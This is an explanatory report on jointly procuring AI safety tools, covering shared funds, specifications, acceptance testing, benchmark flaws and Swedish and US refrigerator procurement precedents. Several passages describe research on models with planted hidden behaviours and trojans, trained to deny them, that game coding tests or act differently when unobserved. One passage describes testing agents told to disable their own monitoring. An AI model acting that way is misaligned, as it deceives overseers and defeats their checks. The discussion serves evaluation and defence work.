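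The European Union's Public Buyers Community also brings officials together to share knowledge about buying AI. It has published model contract clauses in every EU language, with one version for high-risk AI systems and one for others. Experts reviewed the clauses, and the community has invited public bodies to pilot them. Each body still makes its own purchase, but if many used the same clauses, evaluators could prepare one set of evidence for many customers.

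### Developers pool money for grants and free tools

Rival developers have paid into a common fund before. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with several philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page gives the fund's size as more than $10 million, about the price of the test suite in the example.

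The fund has given out two rounds of grants. In December 2025 it announced 11 new grantees, which received more than $5 million in total, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund had received over 100 proposals. SecureBio received a grant for tests of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm, and Apollo Research received one for software that monitors AI agents for signs of scheming.

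These projects could produce tools that developers need, and the fund asked for proposals on particular subjects such as biosecurity. But the developers did not agree to use the results or to pay for more of the tools that worked. A grantee with a good test would still have to find customers.

The fund's history also shows why a group should plan for its manager to leave. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, then took over directly, so the fund no longer has an independent administrator. The Forum's member companies pay for it through fees and oversee it through an operating board of their representatives, as Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* explains.

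The UK's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, a newer fund that also includes governments. Its first round awarded £27 million to 60 research projects in eight countries, according to Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*. OpenAI committed $7.5 million, and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also supported it. This shows that governments and competing developers can finance the same programme, although it too gives grants.

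ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit that builds and distributes free, open-source safety software, comes closer to supplying a shared product. Its founding partners include OpenAI, Google, Discord, Roblox and several philanthropies, according to its launch statement (ROOST, 2025). Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding it needs* reported $27 million in funding at the launch in February 2025. ROOST later put the figure at $28.5 million, including in-kind contributions.

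The aim is to stop each company from building the same expensive tools. According to ROOST, its model community now includes PolicyLM, a small AI model from Musubi that reads a platform's written policy and gives a score for each of several categories. This is mostly software for protecting people on online platforms, and a developer could not use it to find out whether its newest model could help somebody make a bioweapon.

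ROOST allows free riding. A few founders pay at the start, and companies of any size can use the software for free. This works as long as the founders gain enough from the tools, or from being seen to support them, to keep paying. The partners have pooled money to produce the tools, but they have not jointly bought a product from an outside supplier.

### The proposal for an international consortium

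A more ambitious plan would bring developers and evaluators into one organisation. Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) proposed this in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*. The consortium would coordinate tests for harms that could affect whole countries or large social systems, and develop standards from that work. They listed only six outside evaluators of such risks in September 2023. They argued that there were too few independent evaluators, that effort was badly divided, and that the field risked a race to the bottom.

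Part of their argument is that a consortium would reduce the number of relationships everyone has to manage. If five developers, six evaluators and three regulators each dealt with everyone in the other two groups, they would need 63 relationships. If each dealt only with the consortium, they would need 14. The consortium would decide which evaluations mattered most, delegate them to evaluators, and handle accreditation. It could also help manage developers' own safety policies and coordinate the response when a test found something dangerous.

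The paper proposed starting with further research, workshops and feedback from the organisations involved. A final proposal and fundraising would follow, and the consortium would form only after that.

Choosing tests and assigning them to evaluators is much of what a buyer group does. To buy the tests as well, the consortium would need a budget and the authority to sign contracts. Its members would then include the evaluators competing for those contracts, a conflict of interest that the GovAI Coalition avoids. To address this, evaluators could advise on what is technically possible, while a separate committee of paying members chooses the supplier and approves the payments.

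## Writing a specification and an acceptance test

Once a buyer group exists, it has to put in writing what it wants. The specification describes the product, and the acceptance test is the agreed test the product must pass before the buyers pay. If either is vague, a supplier could collect payment for a tool that doesn't work.

The quality of an AI evaluation is harder to measure than that of a vaccine or a refrigerator. A health agency can count how many people fall ill with and without a vaccine, and a meter can measure how much electricity a refrigerator uses. But when an AI evaluation finds no fault in a model, the buyer cannot tell from the result whether the model is sound or the test is poor. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test.

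A test that is hard for this year's AI models may be trivial for next year's, whereas a refrigerator will still have to keep milk cold in ten years. *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services*, a paper from the think tank Center for Global Development, notes that governments struggle to specify future upgrades when even vendors can't predict how the technology will evolve. It leaves open whether contracts could be based on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) or whether benchmarks are too volatile.

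### Function and method

A functional specification states what the tool must detect, how reliably, and how many false alarms the buyers will tolerate. A method specification states how the tool must work, for example that it must read a model's internal activity. Compliance with a method specification is easier to check, because an engineer can see whether the tool has the required part, but it excludes suppliers with a better method.

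Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of tool in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about the behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which gives the model many varied pieces of text to continue. A tool that altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest reduced success to 22.3%. The three best tools all worked from the model's inputs and outputs, so a buyer who had insisted on interpretability would have excluded them.

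The specification should also cover whoever uses the tool. One AuditBench model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected answers into its code. An interpretability tool detected activity related to the format of such problems, but the agent using it kept asking generic questions and missed the cheating. The buyers should therefore measure whether an investigator finds more faults in a model when using the tool than without it, and state how many guesses the investigator gets.

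An acceptance test can accidentally require a particular method. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 that one of its models often failed. In 35.5% of these, the scoring tests required particular implementation details. One required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem never mentioned, so correct solutions that used a different name could fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the problem description had left out. The contract could protect suppliers from this by letting them fail only on requirements that it states.

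### Testing with planted faults

The buyers need test cases with known answers. The closest precedent is TrojAI, a programme that a research agency of the US intelligence community started in 2020 to find ways to detect Trojans, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and sets off with a trigger, such as a particular word. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports that TrojAI's test teams built 19,264 models, about half of them with Trojans. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the contracted research teams' detectors on these models. TrojAI funded research and was not a joint purchase, but a buyer group could copy most of its procedure.

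The referee begins by planting several kinds of fault in several ways. In AuditBench, the agent's average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from written descriptions. It was 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. On that group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. If the referee used only models like the easiest group, a supplier could pass with a tool that is nearly useless on models like the hardest. The referee must also confirm that each fault took hold. In one TrojAI round, a model with Trojans qualified only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time.

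Next, the referee adds clean models. Every AuditBench model has a planted fault, so the benchmark can't measure how often a tool wrongly flags a clean one. In TrojAI, false positives were "a major issue", partly because a badly trained model can look like a sabotaged one. Clean and faulty models should therefore be similar in size, training and general ability.

Some models that the referee considers clean will have faults of their own. Reese and colleagues found that models can learn false shortcuts from training data, such as always associating cows with grass, and that attackers may be able to exploit these shortcuts. The contract needs a rule for flags raised on such faults. The referee could investigate each flag and not count it as a false alarm if the fault is confirmed.

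The referee then divides the models into three sets. Suppliers practise on the first, and the referee keeps the second hidden for the official test. TrojAI's teams could submit a new version roughly every 12 hours, so they could tune a detector to the hidden set by trial and error. NIST kept a third set to catch this. A buyer group could also limit each supplier to, say, three official attempts.

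An independent referee should run the test. NIST ran each detector on NIST machines with no internet connection. If it had sent out the hidden models, the teams could have examined them by hand and learned about the Trojans. A buyer group's referee should not be a supplier, or a developer whose models the tool will test. The referee will also need a budget, because building thousands of models is expensive.

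Everyone must agree on the scoring rule in advance. TrojAI first used a rule that heavily penalised confident mistakes, and teams spent significant time adjusting their stated probabilities to suit it. The programme then switched to measuring how well a detector ranks faulty models above clean ones. This measure is sensible for comparing research, but buyers also need a fixed cut-off to know which models the tool will flag.

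Software that repairs models needs a different score, since a crude repair could remove the fault by ruining the model. TrojAI used

fidelity = [(A₀ − A₁) / A₀] × (C₁ / C₀)

where A is how often the trigger works, C is the model's accuracy on ordinary tasks, and 0 and 1 mean before and after the repair. If a repair cuts the trigger's success from 90% to 30% and accuracy from 80% to 72%, its fidelity is 0.67 × 0.9, or 0.6.

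Finally, the referee repeats the test on newer models. Reese and colleagues report that detectors that worked on image models often failed on language models and took significant work to adapt. They consider the traditional methods obsolete for today's large language models. The largest models in TrojAI had 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so a good result there would be weak evidence that a detector works on a much larger commercial system.

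### What a pass means in practice

Suppose the referee tests a tool on 40 faulty models and 60 clean ones. The tool flags 30 of the faulty models and 6 of the clean ones, so it detects 75% of the faulty models and has a false-alarm rate of 10%. About 83% of its flags (30 of 36) are correct.

That figure is so high only because the referee planted faults in 40% of the models. Suppose that 5% of the models the buyers actually use are faulty. Out of 2,000 such models, 100 are faulty and the tool flags 75 of them. It also flags 190 of the 1,900 clean ones. Only 75 of its 265 flags, about 28%, are right. In general,

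share of flags that are right = dp / [dp + f(1 − p)]

where d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and p the share of models that are faulty.

Reducing false alarms would help more here than improving detection. If the tool detected 95% of faults, the share of its flags that were correct would rise only to 33%. If it still detected 75% but its false-alarm rate fell to 2%, that share would be 66%. The specification should set a separate limit for each rate. A single accuracy target would be useless, because a tool that never flagged anything would be correct for 95% of the models.

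A tool whose flags are mostly wrong can still be worth buying. If the group tests 20 models a year, it should expect about two false alarms, which is probably few enough to investigate. When the tool doesn't flag a model, the chance that the model is faulty falls from 5% to 1.4%.

Sixty clean models are also too few to measure the false-alarm rate precisely. With 6 false alarms out of 60, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 20%, so the share of flags that are correct in use could be as low as 16% or as high as 46%. With 60 false alarms out of 600, the range for the false-alarm rate narrows to about 8% to 13%. The example also assumes that 5% of models have hidden faults, but nobody knows the real share.

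### Defects in the tests themselves

Test suites need to be inspected too, even when experts built them. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers check each of 1,699 problems for SWE-bench Verified, and kept 500. Its audit in February 2026 examined 138 of the 500 and found that at least 59.4% were flawed. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could also reproduce some of the original solutions or problem texts, which means these were in their training data. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

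OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the replacement, SWE-bench Pro, after less than half a year. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. An AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. Leading models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

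Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, had errors on a similar scale. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final count was higher. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that the June update corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total.

Nobody has published the financial cost of these errors, but the repairs took a lot of skilled labour. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems in OpenAI's first audit, and five reviewed each of 286 suspect tasks in its second, for a total of more than 2,200 reviews. The errors also matter for safety, because OpenAI uses evaluation results in decisions about releasing models. A test that rejects correct answers makes a model look less capable than it is. In a test for dangerous skills, that error could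 lead a developer to release a model without enough protection.

### Maintenance, correction and retirement

Even a flawless test wears out. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 language-model benchmarks and found that 29 were saturated, meaning that they could no longer reliably tell the best models apart. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were already saturated. The measure is

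S = exp(−R²)

where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, divided by the estimated margin of error in that gap. S approaches 1 as the gap disappears, and the authors count a benchmark as saturated at 0.7 or above. That happens when the gap is less than about 0.6 of the margin of error.

Benchmarks with hidden questions were no less saturated than public ones, but the sample contained only four hidden ones, so this is weak evidence against keeping questions secret. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the formula assumes a smaller margin of error when there are more questions.

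Akhtar and colleagues recommend deciding at the design stage how to revise and retire a benchmark. A buyer group can do this by putting the rules in the contract. With the $10 million test suite from the earlier example, the group could pay $7 million on acceptance and hold back $3 million for maintenance. The supplier would earn $500,000 every six months for three years if it replaced worn-out questions and the suite passed a fresh test.

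Before the first payment, independent reviewers should inspect a random sample of questions. If 30% of the questions are defective, a sample of 20 is almost certain to include a defective one, but reviewers may not recognise it. Three experts checked each problem in SWE-bench Verified and still missed many flaws. AI-assisted review is now good enough that the contract could require it at delivery and every six months afterwards, with people making the final decision.

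The contract should set a deadline for correcting errors found later and specify who pays for the corrections. The supplier should give each corrected version a new number, list the changes and keep the old version available, as Epoch did with FrontierMath. It should also recalculate important past results, because a developer may have relied on a wrong score when deciding to release a model.

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) covers much of what a retirement clause needs. It proposes letting a benchmark's creators or an outside body, such as a government agency, retire all or part of the benchmark. Whoever does so should publish the reasons, suggest an alternative and explain how to interpret old results. The paper also recommends a named contact, direct notice to important users, and an appeals process with a timetable.

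The referee, rather than the supplier or the developers, should decide when to retire a test. A supplier might want to keep collecting maintenance fees, and San Joaquin and colleagues point out that AI companies have little reason to abandon benchmarks that make their models look good. The trigger for retirement should be measurable. A test of dangerous skills could be retired when two leading models in a row score above 90%, since it could then no longer show which model was more dangerous. A fault detector could be retired when its detection rate on newly built models falls below the contract's minimum.

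### Can anyone specify an alignment tool?

One objection is that the tools people most want are impossible to specify. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and no one can yet write down what a complete solution would be. A planted fault may also be a poor substitute for a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training may leave traces that make their models easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour emerged more diffusely. A model that detects a test may also behave well only until the test ends. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written, according to NPR, that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when models believe nobody is watching.

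This objection is a good reason not to order a tool that "proves a model is aligned" or "detects deception". No acceptance test could show whether the supplier had delivered it, and the buyers might pay for false confidence. The objection is weaker for narrower products. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that evaluation results become less reliable as the scope widens from a single model to a larger system and then to several interacting agents, which supports buying tools with a narrow purpose.

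Monitoring software is a good candidate. The referee could give AI agents a mix of ordinary tasks and secret instructions to disable their own monitoring, then record how often the software catches the attempts. A specification might require it to catch 90% of them while flagging no more than 1% of ordinary tasks, and set a maximum running cost. The agents' attempts could be cruder than those of a model with its own reasons to hide, so the contract should promise detection of only the kinds of sabotage tested.

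## Commissioning tools through buyer groups and catalytic procurement

Buyers with a good specification for monitoring software still need someone to build it. They can order the software themselves, let a public body organise the order, or pay several teams to do the research first. Energy agencies and electricity companies faced the same choice in the early 1990s, when they wanted refrigerators that no manufacturer yet sold.

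### Four ways to order something new

In public procurement for innovation, a public organisation orders a product to perform functions that no existing product performs, so the supplier must develop something new or improved before it can deliver. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Edquist, Vonortas and Zabala-Iturriagagoitia's (2014) book on the subject, contrasts this with ordinary procurement, in which a public agency buys a finished product off the shelf.

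Researchers distinguish two types of procurement by who will use the result. In direct procurement, the buyer is also the end user. In catalytic procurement, a public body acts as the buyer for the benefit of other users, and gives them coordination and technical help. Related research adds a third type, cooperative procurement, in which public and private organisations buy a new product together and both use it.

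Pre-commercial procurement is the purchase of research results, sometimes including a prototype. Edquist and colleagues treat it as a separate category because the buyer is not purchasing a finished product in quantity. By their definition, even a tested prototype is not an innovation until someone brings it to market or otherwise spreads it widely.

| Type | Who orders | Who uses the result | AI safety example |
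|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | A public body | The same public body | The US Department of Defense's contract with Scale AI to work out how to test its language models |
| Cooperative | Public and private buyers | Both | A government institute and five developers order one biology test suite (hypothetical) |
| Catalytic | A public body, for others | Mainly the others | An agency organises an order for software that stops AI agents from disabling their monitoring, which developers will run (hypothetical) |
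| Pre-commercial | A public body, from several teams | Nobody yet, since the result is research or a prototype | TrojAI's contracts for detectors of hidden behaviours (the closest case) |

Procurement of the same tool can be direct or catalytic, depending on who will use it. If the European AI Office ordered a biology test suite to check developers' models itself, that would be direct procurement. If it ordered the suite for developers to run before each release, that would be catalytic procurement, and the office would then also face the risk that developers might not use a suite they had not chosen.

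Edquist and colleagues also distinguish incremental procurement, where the product is new only to its user, from radical procurement, where it is new to the world. Commissioning a Kiswahili translation of a fraud test would be incremental, while commissioning a reliable detector of deception would be radical and much more likely to fail.

Energy specialists sometimes use "cooperative procurement" to mean a simpler kind of group purchase that spreads existing products. In Nacka, outside Stockholm, about 300 of 440 households ordered new water heaters through their local utility and paid 7,000 Swedish kronor each instead of 12,000. A group discount like this is useful once a good AI safety tool is on sale, but it will not get a missing one developed.

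### A buyer group orders a refrigerator

Sweden's refrigerator purchase was catalytic, and it went through each step an AI buyer group would have to take. *Market Transformation by Technology Procurement and Demonstration* (Nilsson, 1992) describes how it worked.

The first step was to find out what buyers needed. Some of Sweden's largest housing companies owned many flats from the 1960s that were due for renovation, and they supplied each flat with a combined refrigerator and freezer. Tenants paid for the electricity, so an efficient model would not save the companies money. Many companies still preferred one because they wanted modern, environmentally friendly equipment. An AI developer that buys a test for bioweapons risks is in a similar position, since most of the benefit goes to other people.

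The Swedish National Board for Industrial and Technical Development (NUTEK) organised the purchase. Nilsson calls this role the "general procurement agent". The agent brings the buyers together, asks suppliers how demanding the requirements can reasonably be, and keeps the process moving, but usually buys nothing itself. NUTEK's job was easier because three to five companies and major organisations influenced about 80% of the country's demand.

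The average refrigerator on sale used 1.4 kilowatt-hours a year per litre of capacity (counting each freezer litre twice), and the best used 1.18. The group then set a common requirement of 1.0 or less and asked for 0.9 if possible. Nilsson recommends setting two levels like this because a supplier that can already meet the minimum then has a reason to go further. A group buying monitoring software could do the same by requiring it to catch 90% of attempted sabotage and paying more for 95%.

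Five companies entered the competition. NUTEK accepted three entries and paid each company 100,000 kronor, then about $16,000, towards the cost of its bid. Electrolux won with a model that used 0.79 kilowatt-hours per litre, a third less than the best refrigerator on the market.

The guaranteed first order was small. The buyers sought at least 500 units and first ordered about 600, according to The Results Center's *NUTEK, Swedish Refrigerator Procurement*, while Nilsson records that 800 qualified for NUTEK's subsidy. The buyers received 1,500 kronor per unit because the winner had met the higher level, instead of the 1,000 kronor offered for the lower one. Bid payments, subsidies and administration came to about 2 million kronor, or $320,000.

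Swedes bought 100,000 to 150,000 of these appliances a year, so the first order was less than 1% of annual sales. Electrolux was presumably more interested in the rest of the market, and in customers whose choices other buyers copied. An AI buyer group could not offer the same incentive. If only ten organisations in the world need a bioweapons test and all ten are in the group, there are no other customers, so the first order would have to pay for most of the development, not just prove that somebody wants the product.

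Nilsson's checklist for such purchases also includes agreed measuring methods and full-scale tests of prototypes in a realistic environment. These field tests can reveal problems that the acceptance test misses. Monitoring software might catch 90% of planted sabotage in a laboratory and still fail inside a company because nobody reads the alerts it produces at three in the morning. For the field test, one developer could run the software on its own agents for three months before the other members install it.

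The last step is wider sales, where Sweden's results were mixed. Buyers had purchased 3,350 of the Electrolux model by the mid-1990s, and The Results Center reports that efficient models rose from less than 1% of the market to 5%. Other large European manufacturers planned products with similar performance, and Electrolux also used the technology in separate refrigerators and freezers. But efficient models still had only 6% of the market in 1996, according to Suvilehto and Ofierholm's *Swedish Procurement and Market Activities*. By the time of their 1998 review, half of the models on offer were efficient, and these cost only about 100 kronor more.

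Price was probably part of the problem at first. Nilsson put the extra cost of the winning model at up to 1,200 kronor and the electricity savings at 80 to 150 kronor a year. A buyer who paid the full 1,200 kronor without a subsidy would need at least eight years to recover it.

### Why some products sold and others didn't

NUTEK's programme completed or started 25 procurements in about ten years, with widely varying results. One group bought 26,000 electronic ballasts, which regulate the current in fluorescent lamps. This was roughly five times as many as the country had been buying in a year. NUTEK then paid for demonstrations in offices, trained buyers, and subsidised property owners who met its lighting standard. Three years later, 72% of the subsidised owners surveyed were still following the standard.

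Suvilehto and Ofierholm expected the lighting programme to save about 390 gigawatt-hours a year by 2010, at a total cost of 37 million kronor. Only 2.2% of that saving would come directly from the subsidised installations. The rest would depend on consultants and electricians who learned about the new lighting and then recommended it to other clients. The agency that ran the programme made this forecast, so the figure for indirect savings could be much too high. Even so, the people who advise buyers plausibly mattered more than the subsidy.

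NUTEK's ventilation purchase, announced in 1994 and completed in 1996, went badly. The winning unit met the energy requirement, but the manufacturer had sold only two by the time Suvilehto and Ofierholm wrote their review. They suggest that the group had asked for only one power class, which was not very common, and that NUTEK had done little to promote the result. Other companies in the ventilation business had also shown little commitment to it.

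An AI safety tool could fail in the same way if it works only with one developer's agents. It might pass its acceptance test and still be useless to the other nine members. Before writing the specification, the group should ask each member which systems the tool must connect to, who will operate it, and what would stop that person from using it.

Sometimes buyers hold back because they distrust the product. In Sweden in the mid-1980s, poor heat pumps ruined the product's reputation and sales collapsed. NUTEK ran a competition for small heat pumps, had all the proposed systems tested, and set up a telephone advice line for homeowners. The winners cost about 30% less than earlier pumps, and total sales then rose sharply. The manufacturers' trade association said the purchase had restored the product's credibility. Buyers who have repeatedly seen AI benchmarks turn out to be faulty may need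 similar reassurance, and could value a trusted independent test more than a discount.

### The Golden Carrot

The American programme was much larger and had a single winner. Twenty-four public and private electricity utilities set up a nonprofit company, the Super Efficient Refrigerator Program, in 1991 and committed more than $30 million to it. The prize became known as the Golden Carrot. Government agencies and environmental groups helped to design the programme, but the utilities funded it. Because the utilities would not use the refrigerators themselves, the programme was close to catalytic procurement, with the utilities doing much of what a public body would normally do.

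The timing was deliberate, because an international treaty prohibited manufacturers from using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer, in refrigerators from January 1996, and the utilities feared that the replacements would make refrigerators less efficient. They required a model without CFCs that was at least 25% more efficient than the 1993 federal standard. *Super Efficient Refrigerators*, the organisers' own account by Feist, Farhang and colleagues, describes a goal of 25% to 50% or more.

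Lee and Conger (1996), in *Market Transformation*, evaluated the programme for the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Fourteen manufacturers responded to the call for proposals in July 1992. Whirlpool beat the other finalist, Frigidaire, in June 1993 with a design at least 29.7% better than the standard, and committed to making and distributing 250,000 refrigerators in the utilities' areas.

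The utilities would pay Whirlpool the $30 million gradually, at about $120 for each refrigerator sold, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Cool $30 Million*. If Whirlpool sold only 100,000, it would get $12 million, and the utilities would keep the rest. This protected the utilities from paying for an unpopular product, but Whirlpool had to finance the development, which it could do as a big manufacturer. An AI evaluator with 30 employees probably could not finance its own development work, so a buyer group would need to pay it in stages as the work progressed.

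The technology worked. Whirlpool began production more than 18 months before the CFC deadline, and in 1995 it cut the refrigerator's energy use by another 16%. In mid-1993 no major manufacturer had made a refrigerator of any size that used 25% less energy than the standard allowed, but by January 1996 shops could order more than 75 such models without CFCs, from several manufacturers. A participant in the negotiations over the next federal standard said the Whirlpool model had served as evidence that an efficient, CFC-free refrigerator was affordable to make. A working AI safety tool could likewise serve as evidence for a legislator who is reluctant to require something that doesn't exist.

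Sales were less impressive. The companies treated the key sales figures as confidential, so Lee and Conger interviewed dealers instead. Participating dealers estimated that the model made up about 14% of their sales in its category, and some said its sales had fallen after the first year as publicity faded. A simple regression suggested that the model would have taken about 30% of sales with no price premium, and that each $100 of premium reduced its share by about 10 percentage points.

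Whirlpool had promised to use the prize to keep the price close to that of comparable models. But about a fifth of the dealers said a higher price deterred customers, and those who saw price as a problem put the difference at $150 to $400. The evaluation found signs that some dealers charged extra for refrigerators on which Whirlpool was also collecting the $120. The utilities had paid the manufacturer without controlling what the customer paid. If an AI buyer group subsidises a tool, the contract should set the price users pay and require reports on how many organisations use it.

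Whirlpool also sold a nearly identical refrigerator, the "Energy-Wise", in the rest of the country. It later withdrew that model because it sold poorly, which BuildingGreen's *Whirlpool Discontinues "Energy-Wise" Refigerators* attributed to its $1,500 price. The subsidised version remained on sale in the utilities' areas for a while. When researchers in Florida later looked for one for an experimental house, Whirlpool had discontinued the model they needed and had none left in its warehouse, according to Florida Solar Energy Center's *Our Quest for a SERP Refrigerator*.

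### One winner or several

Many manufacturers disliked the winner-take-all rule. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but Lee and Conger agreed that relying on one producer was risky. Lee and Conger suggested that future programmes set a performance level and reward every product that reaches it, though they were unsure how far this would push the technology. Manufacturers may aim higher when they have to beat their rivals than when they only have to reach a set level.

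A later US programme for small compact fluorescent lamps did lead to many products, with suppliers introducing 17 new lamps between May 1998 and April 2000. Its competition set demanding requirements for size and performance. Sales passed 3.3 million by the end of the programme, according to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2003). But lamps are cheap and millions of people need them, so the market had room for several suppliers.

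There may be room for only one supplier of a specialised AI test. Three complete versions of the $10 million biology test suite would cost $30 million, but its ten buyers stand to gain only $20 million unless the second and third versions find faults that the first missed. Monitoring software has more potential users and each developer needs a tailored version, so rewarding two or three suppliers makes more sense. The group would also have an alternative if one supplier closed, raised its prices, or sold itself to an AI developer.

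### Paying for research in stages

Suvilehto and Ofierholm warn that procurement differs from research, where failure is normally acceptable. Buyers plan to use the product and may take a considerable risk by committing to it. Pre-commercial procurement reduces that risk when nobody knows how to build the tool.

It usually has three stages. Several suppliers first write competing designs. The best of them build prototypes, and the best of those make a small number of early versions, which future users test in real conditions. After each stage, assessors judge the results against criteria the buyer published in advance and drop the weakest suppliers, who keep the payment for the work they have finished.

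Suppose an institute wants a tool that finds sabotage in code written by AI agents. It pays five teams $200,000 each for a design, three of them $1 million each for a prototype, and two of them $2 million each for a field trial. The total is $8 million. One team going through all three stages would cost $3.2 million, so the competition costs an extra $4.8 million. If each team independently has a 30% chance of succeeding, the probability that at least one of the five could succeed is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

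That figure assumes that the assessors never drop the only team that would have succeeded. The first cut is the riskiest because a written design gives them little evidence to judge by. The figure also assumes that the teams' chances are independent, but all five could fail for the same reason if the science is missing.

In the usual European version, each supplier keeps the intellectual property in what it develops. The public buyer may use the results free of charge and can require the supplier to license them to others on fair terms. The buyer should pay less because the supplier can sell the product elsewhere. This arrangement works well for monitoring software. A contract for a secret test of dangerous capabilities would also have to bar the supplier from selling the questions to a developer that might train on them.

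The weak point is that a buyer that has paid for research and early versions normally has to hold a separate competition before it buys in quantity. A successful team could therefore finish with a good tool and no customer, as could the grantees of the developers' AI Safety Fund. Edquist and colleagues note that pre-commercial procurement can be the research phase of a larger purchase. A buyer group could use it that way by agreeing, before the first stage, to hold a competition for a stated number of licences if any prototype meets the specification.

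Reese and colleagues already consider TrojAI's traditional detection methods obsolete for today's large language models. A staged programme that takes five years could likewise deliver a tool for models that nobody uses any more. For AI, each stage should probably last months, and the final trial should use models released after the competition began.

### What governments commission now

Governments almost always buy AI evaluations directly. The European AI Office, for example, buys advice from METR and Epoch AI for its own use.

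These contracts keep specialists employed and help officials learn what to ask for, but they don't organise wider demand. No developer has to adopt the manipulation tests that FAR.AI is developing for the office's consortium.

Support for METR from the UK's AI Security Institute resembles a grant more than an order for a specified tool. The US institute authorized Scale AI to test models in 2025, which might have attracted customers to the company. But the authorization was not an order for a stated number of tests, and a smaller evaluator could not have relied on it to hire staff.

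Ordinary public tenders can also keep new suppliers out. The average number of bids in EU procedures has roughly halved in a decade, and more than 40% of competitive procedures now attract only one bid, according to figures cited in *Does Public Procurement Select (Real) Outsider Innovation?* (Krieger, Steines and colleagues, 2026). Buyers award about 60% of EU-wide tenders on lowest price alone.

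Krieger and colleagues combined a survey of German firms with records of contracts from 2006 to 2023. Firms that had already won a particular type of tender were more likely to win that type again. Price-only tenders tended to go to firms whose innovations were new only to the firm, while tenders that also scored other criteria were associated with products new to the market. These links with innovation largely disappeared among firms that had supplied the public sector before.

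The study shows associations across many industries and does not cover pre-commercial procurement or AI evaluations. It still suggests two easy precautions. An agency that wants a new kind of test should score quality as well as price, and it should not require a record of earlier government contracts. Otherwise, the contract could go to a company that is good at winning tenders but delivers an adapted version of an old benchmark.

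### Would the tool have come anyway?

Additionality is the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the purchase. If a supplier was about to release the same tool, the buyers have paid for something they could have had by waiting.

The Golden Carrot programme mostly sped up changes that would have happened anyway. Vince Anderson of Whirlpool said in 1994 that many of the technologies were already under development but that the programme had pushed the company into production much earlier than planned. Comments from Frigidaire suggested it had halved the normal 18-month development process. In an earlier evaluation, two-thirds of the utilities believed the programme had also sped up the removal of CFCs, but nearly all the manufacturers said it had made no difference because they were already working on replacements.

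Neither group was neutral, since the utilities had put up the money and the manufacturers, who were negotiating over new federal standards, had reason to hide what they could do. The data are inconclusive. More very efficient models appeared after the programme began, but among refrigerators of the same size and style as Whirlpool's winning model, average efficiency improved by about 5% a year both before the 1993 standards had any influence and after the programme started. The programme may have improved the best refrigerators without making the typical one improve any faster.

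Buyers can put a value on speed. If a tool would have arrived anyway at time t₀ and the purchase brings it forward to t₁, the net gain is

G = b(t₀ − t₁) − s

where b is the tool's benefit per year and s is what the buyers pay beyond the price they would have paid later. Suppose monitoring software is worth $4 million a year to a group, and the group pays an extra $5 million to get it early. If it arrives two years sooner, the group gains $3 million. If it arrives six months sooner, the group loses $3 million. It breaks even at 15 months.

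Six months could still be worth a lot if several powerful models come out during that time, because the harm that the tool prevents would count towards b. But the group should make that case explicitly rather than assume that the tool would never have existed.

The simplest check before ordering is to ask suppliers in confidence what they expect to release in the next 18 months. Suppliers have a motive to play down their plans, since revealing them could cost them the contract, so the group should also look at their prototypes, job advertisements and published research. AI developers often build safety tools for themselves. If three members already have similar software in-house, it may be cheaper to persuade one of them to share it.

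The requirement can exclude products that are already on the market. Sweden required energy use about 15% below that of the best refrigerator on sale, so no supplier could win with an existing model. A supplier could still win with a secret prototype, but the buyers would get a product they couldn't previously have bought.

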